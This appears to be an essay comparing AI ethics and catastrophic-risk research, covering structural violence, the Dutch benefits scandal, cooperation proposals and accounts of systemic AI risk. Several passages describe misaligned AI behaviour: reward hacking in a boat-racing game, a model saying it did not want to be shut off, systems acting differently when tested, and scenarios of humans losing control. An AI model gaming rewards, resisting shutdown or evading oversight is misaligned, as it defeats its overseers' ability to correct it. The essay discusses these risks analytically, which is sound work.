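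Galtung calls violence personal when an identifiable person does the harm, and structural when nobody in particular does. He also calls structural violence social injustice. One husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, while a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance are an example of structural violence. He warns that an ethics that condemns only intended harm may end up "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", but he considered it equally wrong to attend only to structures.

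The definition depends on what people think is possible, which Galtung admits is a serious difficulty. He would call it violence when fewer people can read than could have learned to, because almost everyone values literacy. But he would not say the same about religion, where people disagree.

Galtung also says violence can increase because what is possible has improved, even if nobody's life has become worse. By this definition, if an AI system could detect a deadly cancer early but only rich hospitals could afford it, violence would have increased on the day the system began to work. Many people would rather call that unfairness, but the definition explains why critics of AI ask about access and ownership even when a product works well.

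Joy Buolamwini, who has studied facial-analysis companies, applied Galtung's idea of structural violence to the debate about existential risk. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), she writes that seeing physical violence as the ultimate harm, though tempting, makes it easy to forget structural violence. She does not oppose preventing AI systems that kill. She points out that governments could ban lethal autonomous weapons without first accepting that sentient machines are about to destroy humanity, which she calls a hyperbolic jump.

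In Eliza Strickland's interview *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk "of being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She said AI could kill people slowly by keeping them from healthcare, housing and work.

Galtung's idea supports part of this argument. If a hospital's software wrongly turns away a patient who then dies, that death counts as much as a more dramatic one. But extinction would also be violence on Galtung's definition, and vastly more of it. Whether talk of extinction is hyperbole depends on evidence about what machines will be able to do. Galtung's essay contains no such evidence, so it does not help anyone estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI.

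### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A Dutch case helps show what these ideas add. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax office pays in advance and checks later. Over more than a decade, the office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes or jobs. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

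From 2013, the Dutch tax office used an algorithm that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, and staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International explained that the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office after finding its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

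**Who set the rules?** Parliament passed the law on allowances, and the tax office read it very strictly. A parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Ministers and members of parliament had also demanded a tougher line after news reports of benefit fraud.

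Politicians gained because they could say they were acting against fraud. According to Amnesty, the anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to cover its own cost, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible. The state's gain did not last, because it later had to pay at least €30,000 in compensation to each parent it recognised as a victim.

Many of the parents who were harmed had low incomes or a migration background. Lower-income families received larger allowances, so they had more to repay.

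Anyone could appeal in principle, but parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and the court backed the strict rule. If the office decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse a normal repayment plan, so some families had to find the money while still trying to clear their names.

A fairness researcher would start with the score. Removing nationality from it would have been right, but perhaps not sufficient. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) discusses "proxy discrimination", in which an algorithm produces discriminatory effects without any information about race. Income or address could have served as a proxy for nationality here.

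Selbst and colleagues would look at what happened after the score. If an honest parent received €10,000 and could not document €200 of the costs, the strict rule let the office reclaim the full €10,000. Her expected loss was that sum multiplied by her chance of being selected. A better model that halved this chance would halve her expected loss. Reclaiming only the €200 would cut it by 98% without any change to the model. The numbers are invented, but the rule was real, and it harmed families whether or not the algorithm had scored them.

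Both of Young's models of responsibility apply. Somebody chose to use nationality, and a fine is a suitable response to that choice. The committee also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts, since each had helped to keep the strict rule in place, and it took several of them to change it. Only part of the affair was structural in Young's sense. She distinguishes structural injustice from a state's wilfully repressive policies, and some officials kept demanding money after being warned about the effect on families. Galtung would say that those officials committed personal violence within a violent structure.

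### Safety researchers take up "sociotechnical"

Catastrophic-risk researchers rarely wrote about structural violence, but many came to use the STS word "sociotechnical". Some did so through philosophers who worked close to the technology, such as Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel starts from John Rawls's view that justice concerns the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions. Gabriel argues that this structure is itself made up of sociotechnical systems and that AI increasingly shapes how they operate, so principles of justice apply to AI when a court or a welfare office uses it. Young had also started from Rawls, but thought Rawls had said too little about what a structure is.

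In July 2023 *Science* published an editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office. They took the dangers of advanced AI seriously but thought technical work on alignment was too narrow. A system that does exactly what its makers want can still do great harm if the makers want the wrong thing or if nobody can hold them to account. They objected to letting any group of experts, particularly technologists, decide alone which harms count and whose values a safe system should follow.

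*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes testing AI systems at three layers: capability, or what a system produces when testers give it a task; human interaction, or what happens when people use it; and systemic impact, or how its widespread use affects institutions, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a tester would first count a chatbot's false statements, then check whether users believe them, and then study whether people have stopped trusting accurate news as well. Weidinger and colleagues found that most of the existing tests they reviewed measured capability.

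The layers cover different questions, and a good result in one can hide a bad result in another. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes may mislead people more often if they stop checking what it tells them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of its answers are wrong and users catch half the errors, so 5% of its answers mislead someone. If the error rate falls to 6% but users catch none of the errors, 6% of its answers mislead someone, yet a test of capability alone would record an improvement.

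The third layer is much harder to test. Before release, a company can run capability tests and pay volunteers to try the product, but it can't observe a society that has used the product for five years. By the time anyone can, many other things will have changed. Weidinger and colleagues think governments and other outside bodies should do much of this work. That seems right, but it means the layer closest to Young's concerns is the one a developer can most easily leave to somebody else.

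Roel Dobbe, who later co-wrote the paper on regulatory capture with Birhane, thinks the technical approach still dominates. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts for governments, for concentrating on technical remedies. Industrial-safety engineers already look for hazards in how organisations work, and Dobbe wants AI researchers to use their methods from the start rather than add social factors to a finished technical analysis. His proposal has the advantage of using existing methods, although an airline's operators and managers are easier to identify than those of a chatbot with users in every country.

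Calling an AI system "sociotechnical" arguably adds little, since every technology has people around it. Selbst and colleagues themselves write that technology "always involves social actors", so the word would not distinguish an AI system from a bicycle. Researchers might also use the word to sound broad-minded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups which share venues without engaging with each other may borrow each other's concerns as rhetorical cover while leaving their own methods and priorities unchanged.

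One way to judge a use of "sociotechnical" is to ask what the researcher did differently because of it. Studying how judges respond to a score, or what a welfare office does to the people it flags, will find harms that a test of the model would miss. The term adds nothing when a researcher puts it in the introduction and then reports only the model's error rate. By this standard, the second of Weidinger's layers is the most clearly useful, because researchers can already run experiments with users and the results can change what a company releases.

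A researcher who does all this may still leave out much of what Young and Whittaker cared about. Good tests of all three layers might have shown the Dutch tax office that its system was ruining families, but they would not have given parents the right to see their files or a court willing to overturn the rule.

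## On what did proposals for cooperation rest?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published four proposals for bringing the two groups together. They mostly assumed that one group worked on today's problems and the other on future ones, and looked for research or policies that would serve both. None relied on a shared explanation of how AI causes harm. A 2023 essay instead blamed both kinds of harm on the same companies.

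### Concern for society

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) before the term "structural risk" was in use. He calls the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. These groups only partly match AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers. Baum's presentists include engineers who have little interest in the social effects of their work, and some of his futurists want to build a human-level machine mainly because it would be a great intellectual achievement.

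Baum therefore suggested a different division, between "societalists", who favor developing AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who favor developing it for its own sake. Societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most, as people do in ordinary politics, but they would stop treating each other as the main opponent.

Baum thought the two groups could start by making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. This would often mean talking about near-term problems such as discrimination or the safety of medical AI, because most researchers find these easier to take seriously. If the habit lasted, researchers would still have it when today's long-term AI became near-term. Some of them might also think harder about ethics and come to care about future generations. AI ethics researchers might dislike seeing work on discrimination used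 to recruit people to long-term concerns.

The other two activities were technical research and policy. Baum cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of research useful to both sides. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, thought the near-term/long-term distinction was unnecessary for the problems it describes. On policy, Baum expected officials and legal scholars who learned about AI from current cases to be better prepared for later ones.

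The proposal depends heavily on people's motives. Baum reasonably assumes that AI will have better effects if more researchers try to improve them. But the Uber engineers did not need bad motives to turn off the emergency brake, because they had a worried employer with competitors. Most AI companies also say they want to benefit society, so Baum's division could put them on the same side as their critics. Companies and critics could both support one of the lasting policies Baum mentions, a rule to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", and still choose different designs.

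### Time horizons

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. People concerned with the long term should look at current issues because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could greatly affect what happens later. People concerned with the short term could use the other group's forecasts and work on contingencies.

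This gives each group a reason to cooperate without changing its values. However, it gives catastrophic-risk researchers a reason to work only on present problems that have lasting effects. Someone who cares mainly about the far future would help fix a biased court risk score if the bias might become permanent or if fixing it would teach regulators something useful, but a defendant jailed this week because the score wrongly rated them high-risk needs help even if neither is true.

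In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) thought the distinction between near-term and long-term problems was causing trouble. Writers used "long-term" to mean that a problem would arise late, involved very advanced AI, was speculative, or could be enormous. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was about whether the risk was important and tractable enough to work on already.

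Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the distinction with four dimensions, each a scale rather than a binary choice. The table rates three problems on these dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention all three but do not rate them this way, so the ratings are rough judgements.

| | Bias in court risk scores | Weaker norms of privacy | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** how advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Already in use | Far beyond the systems of 2020 |
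| **Impacts:** when do the effects come? | At once, but they may last for generations if jail costs people jobs and homes | Gradually, perhaps over decades | Later, and perhaps permanently |
| **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem? | Unequal false alarms are measurable, but lasting effects are harder to trace | People can see norms changing but not where this will lead | Experts disagree about whether it will happen at all |
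| **Extremity:** how large is the harm? | Severe for the people detained | Small for most people, but very large if a government abuses the data | Up to human extinction |

The first two problems involve "near-term" capabilities but have at least partly "long-term" impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such problems for belonging to neither camp, and they classed most of their own work as addressing them. They described the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, as squarely focused on current systems and immediate effects.

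Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity mainly as reasons for choosing a subject. One researcher wants a problem that people understand well enough to solve, and another wants the one that could do the most damage. They suggest that this tension may be central to the divide. Moral disagreements also matter, such as whether people have a special duty to those alive today or to the worst off. Factual disagreements matter too, such as how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can prepare for its later dangers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng doubted that such preparation would be productive, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

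They make the modest recommendation that researchers say which dimension they mean, state their assumptions and try to understand other people's. This would have helped with Etzioni's misreading of Bostrom, but people who fully understand each other can still disagree about whom to help first.

None of the four dimensions describes what causes a harm. The table would look the same whether a court's biased score and an uncontrollable machine both came from institutions that cut corners under pressure or had unrelated causes. Whittlestone addressed causes two years later, in the post on structural risk with Clarke.

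Other proposals sought common ground in the medium term. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) considered a period that might matter to both presentists and futurists. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, proposes focusing on the next 5 to 15 years. It draws on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's effects are hard to predict, but by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. A middle period might avoid both problems. The piece also warns that power in the hands of technology companies could entrench discrimination and lock in inequality, which is close to a structural argument, but its case for cooperation still rests on the choice of time period.

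### Agreement without a shared theory

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two groups could cooperate on policy without resolving their deeper disagreements. They based this on a legal idea, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure but disagree about the reasons for it.

The idea comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of a law to protect endangered species. One supporter believes people have duties to nature, another cares about stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure species will provide a medicine. They don't need to agree on the reason for the law before voting for it.

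Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different moral views. He also describes the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved and lacked the evidence to set each sentence by how much crime it would deter. They instead based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences courts had given in the past. Sunstein admits that this may have preserved ignorance or prejudice, and that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome.

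People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement incompletely theorized too, but he is mainly interested in agreement on a particular result and a modest reason for it. He contrasts this with John Rawls's greater interest in how people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstract principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein says that people who disagree on an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity".

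Stix and Maas proposed using such an agreement only when the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve and both sides want to address an urgent practical problem. They thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was young, and they expected it to become harder to influence once politicians and the public had settled on a way of thinking about AI. If researchers kept quarrelling in the meantime, officials might treat them as rival interest groups and ignore them.

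They suggested several subjects for joint work, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, AI-generated disinformation, and the use of AI to steer people's behaviour without their knowledge. Someone who studies surveillance might want to restrict this last use because companies use it to exploit their customers. A catastrophic-risk researcher might worry that it could lead to "value lock-in", where one generation or party uses technology to impose its values indefinitely. Both could support the same transparency rules.

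Stix and Maas used three historical cases to show why unity matters:

- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003 Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about whether tiny machines could build things molecule by molecule. The argument left the public with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think the division may have weakened its influence on policy.
- **Recombinant DNA.** Scientists had learned to combine genes from different organisms and feared they might create new diseases. In 1975 they met lawyers at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for the research.
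- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists came together to oppose defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

The cases are better evidence for cooperation in general than for this kind of agreement. The opponents of missile defence shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so their agreement was quite thoroughly theorized. The scientists at Asilomar could apply the standards in their own laboratories, whereas most AI ethics researchers have no control over how a company trains its models. Nanotechnology is the closest match, because Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what the technology could do, but in that case cooperation failed.

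Stix and Maas acknowledged the limits of such an agreement. It may collapse when AI changes, and because the parties have not explained their reasons for it, it may be impossible to predict when. It is also a stopgap, and adopting one policy too early might cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. The case for it assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. The worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

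The proposals recommended focusing on specific measures, such as a certificate for AI products that pass "safety tests X, Y, Z". But the two groups would probably disagree again about which tests to use. An AI ethics researcher might ask for error rates among different groups of patients or defendants, while a catastrophic-risk researcher might ask whether the system behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. A regulator with enough money could do both, but if it could afford only one, it could no longer rely on the agreement to decide which.

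Sunstein's case for such agreements also fits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. He thinks judges show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments when they can avoid it, but he makes an exception for commitments that rest on demonstrable errors of fact. In 2021 nobody could demonstrate whether AI would escape human control, so leaving the question open made some sense. It makes less sense as evidence accumulates, because one group may then be asking for policies that are no longer justified.

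Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later defended the similarly limited aim of connecting the groups' research problems without trying to unite their communities or worldviews.

### The power of AI companies

Gideon Futerman wanted much more than this. In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, published soon after the release of GPT-4, he argued that both groups face the same cause of harm: a few AI companies can make decisions that affect much of humanity without oversight. That year, a letter calling for a pause in AI development led the two groups to quarrel in public.

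Futerman asks the reader to imagine two worlds. In one, AI is a "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a program that strings words together without understanding them, and AI companies use grand promises about the future to excuse the harm their unreliable products do now. In the other, AI is close to superintelligence, and the same companies are risking everyone's lives without permission. Futerman thinks the disagreement over which world is real matters scientifically but much less politically, because the same people need to be stopped in both.

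The essay therefore calls for a broad coalition to slow or halt research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, to counter hype, and to bring the companies under public scrutiny. Futerman suggests limits on computing power, competition law, liability for harmful outputs, and support for copyright lawsuits. Futerman also argues that catastrophic-risk researchers should admit that AI ethics researchers were broadly right about corporate power, and that they can offer in return urgency and a greater willingness to regulate research before a product exists.

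This goes further than the earlier proposals because it explains why the same policy might help with both problems. It is also closer to Whittaker's argument about corporate control than to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, which often traces risky choices to pressure from rivals. Futerman says it is wrong to blame humanity as a whole and names OpenAI and DeepMind as the main companies to worry about. If competition is the deeper cause, stopping those two would help only until others took their place. Futerman would presumably answer that a strong enough coalition could restrain the others too.

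Futerman cites solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, as evidence that coalitions can do this. Futerman says a smaller and poorer coalition held up its development for at least a decade. That is encouraging, but solar geoengineering companies have very few customers, while AI companies sell products that people already use and can spend the proceeds on lobbying.

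A reader of the essay raised the further problem that members of a coalition may stop saying things their allies find strange. For instance, a catastrophic-risk researcher might avoid talking about extinction to keep AI ethics researchers on board. Someone else replied that this was a real drawback, but that allies also know things the group does not.

### Does a common cause imply a common remedy?

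Even if Futerman is right about AI companies, they don't cause all the harm that AI ethics researchers study. The Dutch tax office began scoring parents two years before OpenAI existed, and a halt to AGI research wouldn't have helped those parents. Futerman could fairly answer that powerful companies now sell AI to many such offices. But governments also choose to buy harmful systems, and some build their own.

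Even if the harms shared a cause, that would not settle the remedy either. Smoking causes both lung cancer and house fires, but a smoke alarm helps only with fires. Quitting smoking would remove this cause of both. Futerman argues roughly the same for stopping AGI research, which would remove the danger at its source in both worlds, so the groups need not agree on which world they are in.

The logic is sound if halting the research is worthwhile in both cases. Halting is easier to defend if superintelligence is close, since preventing extinction justifies almost any sacrifice. If AI is a stochastic parrot, the main harm comes from people who use it where they shouldn't, so a hospital or a court could refuse to use it while research continued. Futerman objects that research gives companies money and influence, which make careless use more likely, and that rules on use can break down. Both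 are possible, but they are reasons to slow research a little, or to regulate the companies, before they are reasons to stop it altogether. The two groups might agree that research should be restricted but disagree widely about how much they would give up to restrict it.

With some remedies they might not even agree on the direction. Competition law is on Futerman's list, and one thing governments can do with it is break up a large company. Suppose one company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a court divides it into five smaller ones that each have a 3% chance. If the chances are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for the hikers on the avalanche slope, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

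1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵ ≈ 14%

These figures are invented, and smaller companies might be unable to afford the most dangerous systems. But the break-up would reduce the risk only if it cut each company's chance of causing a catastrophe to about 1% or less. Someone who thinks AI could never cause such a catastrophe would put the chance at zero either way, and might think the break-up an excellent idea because no single company would have so much influence over universities and governments.

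The other remedies also look different depending on what one expects AI to do:

| Remedy | If AI's abilities stay limited | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harmful outputs | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Limits on computing power | Leave most harmful uses of existing systems alone | Could slow the most dangerous research |
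| Copyright lawsuits | Protect artists and writers | Help mainly by making training more expensive |

A dispute from 2025 shows that people can agree on proposals without sharing a view of AI's abilities. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world within about a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. After a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, both sides contributed to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that whistleblowers should be better protected. Neither side represents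 AI ethics as a whole, but they disagreed about much the same factual question that Futerman wanted to set aside.

Most of these measures would help people find out what AI companies are doing. That is useful whatever they find, which may be why agreement came fairly easily. The two sides disagreed more about how to control AI. Kapoor and Narayanan thought other safeguards could provide much of the protection even if alignment remained imperfect. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expected such safeguards to fail once AI became superhuman, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough.

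They also had reason to disagree about who should have access to powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which defends the "normal technology" view, favours resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. It calls nonproliferation brittle because that approach "relies on a single chokepoint". Futerman's limits on computing power would rely on such a chokepoint. That is probably their main appeal to someone who expects superintelligence, since there may not be much time to spread defences throughout society.

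## Can one causal account cover present harms and catastrophe?

Futerman blamed the same companies for biased products and for the danger of superintelligence, but did not explain in detail how either harm arises. Four papers written between 2023 and 2025 proposed explanations for both.

One causal account could cover both present harms and catastrophe if the same thing causes both, as Futerman thought, or if present harms themselves lead to catastrophe. Only in the second case would fixing a court's biased risk score also slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

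### One cause for both

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out to list every way AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure ends up on some branch. Their questions are about accountability and lead to six types of risk.

| Type of risk | Who made the AI, and what did they expect? | Example |
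|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of them mainly accountable | Trading programs from different companies crash the stock market |
| Bigger than expected | One group that expected no major effect | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks online |
| Worse than expected | One group that expected to do good | An email assistant slowly teaches its users to distrust each other |
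| Wilful indifference | One group that foresaw harm and went ahead for profit or influence | A company keeps a feature that makes money and harms its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | People outside government who meant harm | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |
| State weaponisation | A government that meant harm | An army uses AI in a civil war |

A tree like this covers every risk by construction, so its coverage is weak evidence that it is useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive. Their tree is more useful than that because knowing who is accountable helps a regulator decide where to act. It still fits some cases awkwardly, because most of its questions are about the people who create an AI system. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, much of the harm came from a strict law and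 the officials who applied it.

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 structural perspective under diffusion of responsibility, where they also tell two fictional stories. In the first, somebody publishes a free program that predicts things about people from public data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the program too, and since unemployment predicts property crime, they investigate unemployed people more often. News of the arrests spreads on social media and becomes new data for the program.

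The second story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and other versions soon do engineering. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually a group of fully automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mostly with each other. Critch and Russell call this a "production web", which doesn't need people as workers or customers. For years life gets better, with cheaper products and generous severance pay. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, they depend on those companies too heavily to switch them off without great hardship.

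In the first story, some people lose control of their lives to a process that nobody runs. Critch and Russell claim that this could happen to all of humanity, as it does in the second story.

The early links have some support. Research connects unemployment with crime, and in 2010 trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people reversed the damage. Oil and tobacco companies have resisted regulation for decades. But nobody has seen an economy that runs without people. Critch and Russell illustrate the idea with algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers, and with ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, but these analogies aren't evidence that such an economy is likely.

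The two stories also differ in who gains. In the first, employers get a cheap way to screen applicants and would probably defend it. This is close to structural injustice in Young's sense, where some people benefit from the arrangement that harms others. In the second, many people benefit along the way, but hardly anyone does by the end. A campaign against the production web might therefore find allies at that point, if it were not already too late.

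Critch and Russell also claim that present harms could lead to catastrophe. They describe racism, misinformation, election interference and other injustice as "risk factors" that affect humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation. Doctors can say roughly how much smoking raises the chance of lung cancer, but Critch and Russell don't estimate how much racism raises the chance of extinction, or trace a path from one to the other. One possible path is through mutual distrust, which would presumably make it even harder for people in the second story to agree on when to slow down.

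Their remedies would help in both cases. They want a regulator to test algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration tests food and drugs. Traces of lead in food can damage people's mental health over many years, but nobody would notice them in a single meal, so an agency has to check for them. They also want an institution that can see how algorithms interact worldwide, since a company looking only at its own systems may never notice the problem.

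Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, looked for a connection in the technology and in the pressures to build it. They presented their paper at FAccT, at a time when few papers joined the two fields, and urged researchers there to prepare for systems that act with less human direction. They call such systems more "agentic" and list four features, each a matter of degree:

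- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without telling it how to reach the goal.
- **Directness of impact:** the system affects the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on each other, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Someone who uses a search engine to review the research on a topic still has to choose the papers, read them and write the review. A more agentic system could do all of this given only the topic. A factory robot may work for days without an operator, but Chan and colleagues would not call it agentic, because it affects only the product it is making.

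Chan and colleagues expected such systems to cause harms that are systemic (pervading society) or delayed (appearing long after their cause). One example is a rent-setting program that may have helped to raise rents across the United States, which would make a search like Sandy's even harder. Another is software that recommends videos and is rewarded for keeping people watching over a long period. Researchers have shown that this reward gives the software an incentive to change what people want to watch. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether social media harms mental health or increases polarisation.

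Chan and colleagues also expected "collective disempowerment", in which people lose the ability to decide together how to run their communities. Separate organisations might each hand over a few decisions until nobody is in control. Or power might collect in what other scholars call the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, executives, investors and professors. Concentrated power was already a familiar subject at FAccT, as loss of control was among catastrophic-risk researchers. The paper also includes other worries from catastrophic-risk research. One is reward hacking, as when a program playing a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the course. Another comes from an experiment in which further training made a language model more likely to say it wanted wealth and did not want to be shut off, though Chan and colleagues caution that saying this is different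 from acting on it.

Chan and colleagues forecast that companies would deploy more agentic systems, and the 2026 study of software tools for AI agents suggests that this forecast has held up well. But agency explains little about the harms that AI ethics researchers had already documented. The Dutch tax office's algorithm only produced a score, yet it helped to ruin families. More agency could make such harms larger or harder to stop, so it looks more like an aggravating factor than a cause. The pressures that Chan and colleagues list, including profit, military competition, scientific prestige and weak regulation, are better candidates for a common cause.

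Some scholars object that calling a program an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues reply that employers can be liable for harm done by someone they hired carelessly, and that the same could apply to those who deploy AI. Others object that forecasts of this kind treat technological progress as inevitable. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban a system and also study how to reduce its harms in case that fails. Both replies are reasonable, although a company could cite research on reducing harms as evidence that it has them under control.

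### From ordinary harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), who had earlier applied Young's ideas to algorithmic fairness, made the fullest case that present harms could lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* uses the term "decisive" for the usual account, in which a superintelligent machine causes a sudden, enormous event, as in the paperclip maximiser scenario. The paper's alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until something it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

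Her scenario is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people keep their opinions to themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

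Then someone uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and after years of false information they are unwilling to believe officials trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

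Simple arithmetic shows why weakened resilience could matter so much. Suppose that after a blackout a country can fall back on backup power, working banks, trusted news and help from abroad. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together once in 10,000 blackouts. If other harms raise each chance to three in ten, all four fail together 81 times in 10,000. Restoring just one to its old reliability would reduce that to 27. Real failures would not be independent, since banks need electricity too, so a joint failure would be more likely even before other harms raised the chances.

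This argument gives a catastrophic-risk researcher a reason to care about disinformation or badly run banks, even if neither could end civilisation alone. But it holds only if each step is large enough, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step in the scenario | What has already happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI corrupts public debate | People make convincing fake videos and images | Reasoned debate becomes nearly impossible |
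| Surveillance destroys trust | Spyware has targeted opposition politicians in Greece and campaigners in Poland | Surveillance becomes almost universal, including in democracies |
| Automation destabilises the economy | Trading programs have caused sudden crashes | Four in ten jobs disappear and few new ones replace them |
| An attack cuts off the power | Local faults have spread through large electricity grids | One attack blacks out three continents |
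| The crises feed each other | COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide | The damage becomes permanent |

The middle column contains much of what AI ethics researchers study, and the evidence there is good. The existential part of the argument depends on the right-hand column. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, and she calls for computer simulations of how different harms might feed back into each other.

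She considers the objection that the whole process may be too complicated to predict. She replies that the world is complicated, so a model that reflects this is more realistic than the paperclip story and can be used to decide what to monitor. Financial regulators watch for systemic risk without being able to predict the next crash, and she proposes a similar network of bodies that would each follow one part of society and share what they learn. Her answer is fair but incomplete, because these bodies would still need some idea of which readings should worry them.

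### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden collapse nor a machine that plots against people. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.

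Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose business to companies that don't. People will then earn and spend less, so businesses will have less reason to make what people want. Expectations could speed this up, since few people will train for years for a job that a machine may soon take over.

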